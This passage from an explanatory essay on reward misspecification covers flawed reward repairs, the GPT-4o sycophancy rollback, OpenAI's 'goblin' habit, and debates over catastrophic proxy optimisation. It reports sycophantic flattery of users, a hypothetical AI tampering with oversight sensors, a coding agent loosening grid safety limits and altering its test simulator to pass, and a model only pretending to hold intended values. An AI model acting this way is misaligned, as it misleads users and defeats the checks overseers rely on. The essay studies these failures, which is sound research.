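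The experiment doesn't show that added confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points. Shorter answers could also be less accurate because, for example, they leave out reasoning that would have led to the right answer. That would fit the steady MMLU scores, since a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter. Under the paper's definitions, the result counts as substitution either way, because another unwanted feature increased and accuracy fell.

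In either case, the repair changed the trade-off rate between length and everything else. At λ = 8, twenty extra tokens lower the reward by 1.6 points. If a twenty-token check makes an answer more accurate but raises the reward model's score by only one point, training removes the check. The reward still included accuracy but gave it too little weight relative to brevity, so accuracy fell sharply in a fairly short training run.

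### Why a fixed test cannot confirm a repair

Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers can't confirm a repair to the reward, because the outcome of training also depends on the starting model. If the reward no longer favours length, for example, training also reduces whatever tends to accompany length in that model's responses.

This invented example follows the construction in the proof. Length, confidence and accuracy are measured in standard deviations, and accuracy is the true reward. The learned reward wrongly gives length a weight of 1, the repair sets that weight to 0, and the KL penalty has strength 1. If the starting model's responses follow a normal distribution, the repair lowers average length by 1 and changes the average of every other attribute by the negative of its correlation with length. In the table, these correlations are 0.5, −0.5 or 0.

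| In the starting model, longer responses are | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Result of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate and equally confident | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| Less accurate and less confident | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement, but with a new bias |
| More accurate and less confident | +0.5 | −0.5 | Bias relocated |
| More accurate and equally confident | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

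The reward model, the repair, the true reward and the test answers are the same in all four rows, so any test score must be the same too. Such a score leaves out how the attributes occur together in the responses the policy starts from.

A second theorem shows that a developer can distinguish the four results by comparing responses from a policy trained on the original reward with responses from one trained on the repaired reward. The developer needs to measure the change in true reward and the change in the average of each unwanted feature other than the one the repair targets. In practice, Lamparth and colleagues recommend best-of-n or a short training run with at least two starting models from different families, tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

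They also recommend reporting how much the repair changes the overall scale of the reward. A repair can change how far the policy moves without changing any rankings, because doubling every reward has the same effect on training as halving the KL penalty.

Like any audit, this one can miss an attribute that nobody thought to measure. It also requires some measure of the true reward, which is easy to get for trivia questions but usually not for the tasks that led developers to use learned rewards.

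### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published repairs. For five of them, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although two of these failures appeared only when they retested the methods. For another 12, the papers measured policies after optimisation and found an improvement, but none tracked enough other features to rule out a new bias. There was too little evidence to determine the outcome for the remaining 13. The review therefore shows that little is known about these repairs, not that most of them fail.

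One of the new tests examined a published method that adjusts rewards after training to remove their correlation with length. Across all the answers to a standard set of prompts, the method looked successful, reducing the average size of this correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy chooses between answers to the same prompt, and among those, all four of the most advanced reward models now tended to give shorter answers higher rewards. For three of them, the correlation was stronger than before the adjustment. On school mathematics problems, all five models that Lamparth and colleagues tested favoured longer answers after the adjustment, and the method reduced the accuracy of the chosen answers by 3.6 points for one of them.

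They also looked for links between unwanted features in existing language model responses. They analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore make such a model more sycophantic. No such effect appeared in the training runs with Llama, but those runs used a different test of sycophancy and different prompts.

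### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The company withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, published on May 2, described the training in more detail. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

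Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably pushed the model towards sycophancy. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

A small change in the weights can reverse the direction of training. Suppose each unit of flattery lowers the primary signal by 1 point and raises the user rating by 3. If the primary signal has 80% of the total weight, flattery changes the reward by −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2, so training reduces it. At 70%, the change is −0.7 + 0.9 = +0.2, so training increases it. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published the real weights.

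OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem:

- **Automated tests.** The results looked good in general, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- **Trials with users.** A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they could share the bias of the new reward signal.
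- **Expert testers.** Some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Sycophancy was not an explicit part of what they checked.

OpenAI had to choose between the positive numbers and the testers' doubts, and it released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It has since said it will include tests for sycophancy in its release process and treat behaviour problems as possible grounds for blocking a release.

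On this account, the failure was mainly misweighting. The combined reward did respond to sycophancy, since a primary signal discouraged it and user ratings probably encouraged it. The update changed their relative influence, so the total reward penalized sycophancy too little or rewarded it. Restoring the old balance would have fixed the problem without adding a new attribute.

GPT-4o's sycophancy was arguably also a failure of omission. A thumbs-up records how a person feels about one response, but it can't record whether months of agreement leave that person worse off. If no other signal captured this either, the reward left out something important. OpenAI's first account suggests as much, since OpenAI promised in it to give long-term satisfaction more weight. But the previous version of GPT-4o was more balanced, even though it was presumably also trained without a good measure of long-term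 effects, so that omission alone can't explain the change. The clearer omission was in the tests, which included no measure of sycophancy that could block the release.

This evidence is limited because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The case does show that developers can make this kind of error in a major product with several reward signals and rounds of testing, and that they can reverse it quickly when users notice the result.

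### Goblins

A less harmful error lasted much longer. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures to a single reward signal. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses, and the increase with GPT-5.4 was even larger.

ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, and one of them, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its responses mentioned goblins at nearly 80 times the rate of other responses. OpenAI compared responses to the same task with and without creature words, and found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the ones with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. In the terms used here, the reward gave positive weight to a spurious feature. The intended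 style included playful metaphors, and creatures were a common way of producing them.

The habit then spread beyond the personality that the reward applied to. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI suggests that responses mentioning creatures also ended up in the examples it used to train later models, which reinforced the habit.

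The theorems about proxy rewards don't cover this kind of spread. They generally assume a policy that maximizes reward in each situation, and this signal rewarded goblins only under the Nerdy personality. A trained network shares what it learns across situations, so a wrong weight that applies to one response in forty can change the other thirty-nine. Measuring the reward model's errors only in the situations where developers use it would miss this effect.

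It also makes such an error harder to undo. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to limit the habit.

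## Arguments about optimisers far stronger than today's

People could watch, stop and retrain every policy in the experiments so far. The more serious worry is about future systems that could reshape the world before anyone could correct them. Nobody can test this by experiment, so the debate depends on arguments, and the two sides often assume different kinds of error in the reward function.

### Leaving out one value

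The best-known argument, in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), is that a future shaped by goals that don't inherit human morals in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. Yudkowsky supports this with three imagined minds, each missing one human value. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued pleasant feelings but not their connection to reality would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky wasn't sure that such a mind is possible.

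He thinks more than one omission would be this bad, but not every one. He also expects the loss to be permanent. A system that lacks a value has no reason to restore it, and most possible maximisers would explore only as long as this helped them find a good option to repeat.

The argument assumes that other goods can't make up for the missing one. In the recommender world, where they can, omission did limited damage. Omission was ruinous where every attribute is indispensable, but even there, a partial error in the weights does little harm. If four attributes matter equally and the proxy gives one of them half its proper weight, the loss equals losing about 4% of the budget.

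Boredom doesn't fit this pattern because it is less a separate attribute than a rule about the others: each repetition of an experience is worth less than the last. A proxy that gets boredom slightly wrong therefore misstates how quickly value falls with repetition. Suppose people value n hours of an experience at the square root of n, and one experience is 10% better than another. They would want 1.21 times as many hours of the better one. If a learned reward has an exponent of 0.99 instead of 0.5, repetition still lowers the value of an experience a little, but the optimiser chooses almost 14,000 times as many hours of the better one. Yudkowsky's dull future can therefore follow from misweighting as well as omission.

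### A face without a nose

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) objects that Yudkowsky's examples show only that value is "not resilient to having components of it moved to zero". They imply little about smaller errors, which she considers more relevant to systems trained on a lot of data. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, she writes, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. A child drawing from memory may forget the nose, just as someone writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, but programs trained on photographs hardly ever forget the nose. Almost none of the faces she saw on a website that generates them had anything blatantly wrong.

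Grace also doubts that small errors matter much. People differ in what they value, and the same person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went. If an AI system's values fell within that range, a future shaped by them should be no worse on average than one shaped by another person. She couldn't think of a slight difference that would be disastrous, and asked whether it would be disastrous for an AI to value satisfaction a little too much relative to joy. For her, the question is therefore how far the learned values are from human ones and how close they need to be.

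She allows for one large exception. Training might produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values. Its real values could then be almost anything, and more accurate training data wouldn't necessarily help.

Yudkowsky's examples mostly involve omission, while Grace expects misweighting that is small everywhere. She is probably right that learning makes complete omission rarer, but realistic AI-generated faces are weak evidence that the remaining errors are small everywhere.

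### Typical faces and highest-scoring faces

Critics of the analogy reply that a program that generates faces only has to produce typical ones, whereas an AI system that is meant to do better than people can't just imitate typical human behaviour. One obvious way to build such a system is to learn a function that scores outcomes and then search for the outcome with the highest score. If you do the equivalent for faces, and search for the image that a current network scores as most face-like, the result doesn't look like a face.

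Defenders of the analogy answered that generators don't work by maximising such a score. If a generator is given the most probable value of its random input, it produces an ordinary face. That is true, but it supports a different method, staying close to examples that people have already produced. It doesn't show that a learned score stays accurate when a system searches for its maximum. Even in milder tests of this with language reward models, true reward fell while proxy reward kept rising.

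The disagreement is partly about what counts as a "small" error. If the learned score is never wrong by more than 1 point about any outcome, even the strongest optimiser will choose an outcome at most 2 points worse than the best available. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, contrasts such a bound with an error that is small on tested examples but may be much larger for policies that only optimisation would reach. It adds that even a bound that holds for every outcome doesn't establish safety if the evaluation leaves out a critical constraint or represents severe outcomes badly.

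Disagreements between people about joy and satisfaction are probably closer to the first kind of error, but the critics have the second kind in mind. In one of their examples, an AI system tampers with all the sensors people use to check on it, so everything looks fine when it isn't. If the learned reward depends on how things look, it may be nearly right in ordinary situations and completely wrong in this one. The weight on tampering could be undetermined, or it could have the wrong sign, as with the concealed installation errors.

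Cross and colleagues show that a proxy with a low error rate can still be catastrophic. They call a proxy catastrophic if increasing optimisation pressure always drives the true reward to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting point and the method of optimisation. In their simplest model, the world has finitely many states, and people give each one a value between 0 and 1. If no state is perfect, a proxy that is wrong about just one state can be catastrophic.

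Their example is a railway junction where two trains approach two switches. People value the four possible settings as follows.

| Setting | Human value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, and a proxy could be right about 99.9% of them and still lead to a crash. The result is less worrying if people consider many states perfect. If 200 out of 1,000 states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about at least 201 states, because it must lower the score of every perfect state and raise a terrible one above them.

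These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. The proxy in the table also makes the largest possible error on the state where an error matters most. Human labellers would be unlikely to overlook a train crash, though they might overlook one dangerous setting among a million. Cross and colleagues conclude that designers should limit optimisation, for example with a quantiliser, which picks at random from the top few percent of options instead of always taking the best. If one of 1,000 settings causes a crash and wrongly has the highest score, a maximiser always chooses it, while a quantiliser that picks from the top 50 chooses it 2% of the time.

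### Knowing what people value

Language models have changed part of this debate. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) addressed researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Yudkowsky. Barnett agreed that they had never expected an advanced AI to lack an understanding of human values. But he argued that they had expected two separate difficulties: writing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and getting an AI to care about maximising it. He wrote that GPT-4 was well on the way to removing the first, because it usually gave a sensible answer when asked whether an outcome was good. If so, the complexity of human values would be a reason to learn them instead of writing them down, but it wouldn't show that alignment is hard.

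Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He thought the hard part was getting the right values into its preferences. Another critic compared Barnett's proposal to a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good. Such a program is short and gives access to real human judgement, but it doesn't solve the alignment problem. Someone objected that a stranger on the phone lacks the context of a decision and thinks too slowly, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision.

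The exchange combines two questions that are easier to answer separately. The first is whether a network represents a value, meaning that its internal features distinguish outcomes that have the value from outcomes that lack it. Barnett is probably right that large language models do this for most familiar values. The second is how much weight the value has in the training objective. A reward model may prefer a confident mistake to a hedged correct answer even if the network it is built on can tell true statements from false ones.

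Asking a language model to judge outcomes directly doesn't avoid this, because its answers then become the proxy reward. In the tests of stylistic features, general-purpose models surely represented flattery, but they favoured it more than people did. A better judge might not have this bias. But Barnett's evidence comes from ordinary questions, so it doesn't address the rejoinder to Grace, which was about outcomes that only a strong search would find.

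A value can also go missing in a third place, the trained policy. Even a perfect reward doesn't guarantee that the policy pursues it, because a policy that behaves well in training may do so for other reasons. Yudkowsky emphasises this "caring" problem, and it is also Grace's exception. It is independent of omission and misweighting in the reward function, so progress on either doesn't solve it.

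### Falling short and making things worse

Armstrong separates two claims about maximising a proxy. The first, that it achieves less than maximising the true reward would, is nearly a tautology. The second, that it eventually makes the true reward fall, depends on what the true reward is. Critics of proxies often move from "not the best outcome" to "a disaster" without an argument.

He shows this by constructing a second true reward for every harmful case. Call the proxy U and the true reward V, and suppose they nearly agree in familiar situations. The second reward, 2U − V, then also nearly agrees with U there. If strong optimisation raises U by 3 and lowers V by 1, the second reward rises by 7, so someone whose true reward it was would gain more than the proxy indicated. This can also happen in natural cases. A person who cares about total welfare might maximise a cautious version of it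 with strongly diminishing returns, and total welfare would then rise faster than the proxy.

We can't tell from familiar situations alone which of these true rewards people have. To expect harm, we have to know more about human values, such as that they have diminishing returns or that the things people value compete for resources. Both are plausible, and the theorems about omission assume something similar. But Armstrong's construction rules out a general argument that any difference between a proxy and the true reward must end badly.

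Even a fall in true reward may be minor. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, give the example of a robot that knocks over a vase, which is harmful but not catastrophic. They measure harm between two reference points. Baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the AI. Orthogonal value is what they would get if events were unrelated to their preferences, for example if every possible state of the world were equally likely at each moment.

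Orthogonal value is usually far lower than the value of the present world, which is unusually well suited to people. They have spent a long time improving it, and they evolved to need things it already contained, such as oxygen. A catastrophe undoes much of this benefit. The scale stops short of the worst possible outcome because the main worry is an indifferent AI, not a malicious one. The paper compares this to people clearing a rainforest, which is catastrophic for the animals but much better for them than deliberate torture.

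In the recommender world, omission reduced the true reward from 16 to 14.1. If orthogonal value were zero there, this loss would be only about 12% of the drop from baseline to zero. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with one missing value could cause nearly the whole drop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem supports a loss that large only if the omitted attributes can fall low enough and matter enough.

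### How much a designer would have to convey

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* contains the most general recent argument that strong optimisation of a learned objective ends in catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues describe a designer whose true reward gives every possible outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer gives an agent a proxy reward, which may be a formula or a network fitted to human choices. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brought them about. Once the designer has fixed the proxy, the agent learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

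Here too, catastrophe means falling below a threshold between two reference values, which differ slightly from the later pair. The higher value is the best a policy can do without any information about the environment or what people want. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a random network falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. The lower value is the best result of fully optimising a reward function unrelated to what people want. A superintelligent robot might rearrange the world to satisfy a random network, and the result would probably look nothing like the world people value.

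Mutual information measures, in bits, how much the proxy reveals about the true reward. If the designer conveys her preferences in a message of fixed length, such as a dataset of comparisons, the message needs at least that many bits. The main theorem gives the minimum for a proxy that avoids catastrophe:

information in the proxy ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments the agent might face. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold and one that lands heads with a probability slightly above the lower reference value.

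A simplified case from the paper shows where the two factors come from.

1. Each outcome is safe with a probability of 1%, independently of the others.
2. The outcomes fall at random into 1,000 groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which.
3. The agent picks the outcome with the highest proxy reward in the attainable group.
4. For this choice to be safe half the time, the top-scoring outcomes of the 1,000 groups must be safe half the time on average. Chance would make only 1% of them safe.
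5. Improving the odds in one group from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.3 bits. Information about one group reveals nothing about another, so the proxy needs at least 2,300 bits.

The proof's model contains only outcomes and their values, with no attributes to omit. A proxy could respond to everything people care about and still contain too little information to be safe. Omission, misweighting and undetermined weights all count as missing information, so in this model the argument for catastrophe from omission also applies to the other two.

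Marklund and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. Its proxy counts power outages and checks whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce shutdowns and changes the simulator so that the code still passes. This raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could prohibit both tricks, but according to the paper there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

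### How large the requirement really is

The size of the bound depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If p is one in a billion and the other values are as in the simplified case, the proxy needs about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. A reward model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters holds 140 gigabytes, so this requirement would be demanding but not absurd.

The paper gives a far larger figure for the coding agent. It suggests that describing one outcome, meaning everything the agent will observe, could take terabytes, and that a safe proxy would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case the first choices weren't attainable. But the theorem counts only the information about the designer's preferences needed to find a safe outcome, not a full description of that outcome. If one outcome in a million is safe, finding one takes about 20 bits, however long its full description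 is. The information needed would be close to the length of the full description only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

Good outcomes may be very rare if most possible sequences of observations are meaningless noise. But a designer could exclude noise with a simple rule. The theorem doesn't allow for simple rules that cover many outcomes, because it assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, learning that one harmful lie is bad gives no information about whether another is.

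Features are useful because the values of different outcomes aren't independent. Suppose the true reward were a weighted sum of 4,096 features that the agent already recognised. The designer could convey every weight almost exactly with 32 bits each, or 16 kilobytes, and those weights would determine the value of every possible outcome. Real values are surely more complicated, but people do judge new situations by the features they share with old ones.

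Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem for a restricted kind of generalisation, in which outcomes fall into known clusters, with the same value throughout each cluster and independent values for different clusters. They argue that the requirement could remain just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. The argument is reasonable for clusters but doesn't cover attributes that apply everywhere, and they leave other forms of generalisation to future work. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against objectives that people specify outcome by outcome, but a much weaker one against a reward model that has learned the right attributes and roughly the right trade-off rates. Under the earlier bound, such a model is safe however strong the optimiser is.

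### A fixed objective and an unlimited optimiser

The theorem also assumes that the designer finishes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. In the simplified case, this is the only reason the proxy needs information about all 1,000 groups. If the designer could wait to see which group was attainable, 2.3 bits would be enough instead of 2,300. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep learning what people want from feedback on its behaviour, by asking about outcomes it is unsure of, or from the environment. Any of these could greatly reduce what the designer has to convey in advance. They work only if the feedback arrives before the agent does something irreversible and if people can recognise a bad outcome, which they can't do if the agent tampers with its sensors.

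The other strong assumption is that the agent knows its environment perfectly and always finds the policy with the highest proxy reward. No physical system can do this. Grace points out that exact maximisation is computationally intractable, and that a system can reliably promote a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it. For instance, it might tidy a house by following a huge number of learned reflexes, without ever looking for a strange new way to keep it tidy. If full maximisation tends to cause damage, customers also have a reason to prefer systems that stop short of it.

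Her critics answer that this depends on the task. A car can drive across town using familiar methods, but a system that prevents all disease would have to find methods nobody has thought of, and a flawed reward is least reliable when it scores unfamiliar methods. A strong search might also exploit noise in the learned reward so thoroughly that its plans become useless instead of dangerous. The result probably depends on whether the errors favour plans that work in the real world, such as disabling a safety limit, or plans that only earn a high score from the reward model.

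Current practice doesn't match the theorem closely either. Developers usually stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters, which no longer explicitly maximises anything. Marklund and colleagues note that some researchers expect such a model to behave as if it were still maximising an objective, but don't settle when it would be safe. Many language reward models also score the text of a reply rather than what happens after someone acts on it, so they are only partly consequentialist. The theorem applies more directly to agents whose reward depends on the result of a long task.

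Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, start from the same gap between training and its objective but draw a more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that errors of approximation, estimation and optimisation guarantee that a trained model deviates from its objective, and that the objective itself will never fully capture what developers want. Without a mathematical description of these gaps, nobody can distinguish harmless ones from those that become disastrous under strong optimisation. The authors call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems, because developers can't tell in advance when optimisation will become disastrous.

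But uncertainty about the breaking point also makes it hard to choose the limit. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, for example, requires a developer to know how far the proxy might be from the true reward. A limit chosen without that knowledge could be too loose to prevent a catastrophe, or so strict that the system is hardly more useful than before training.
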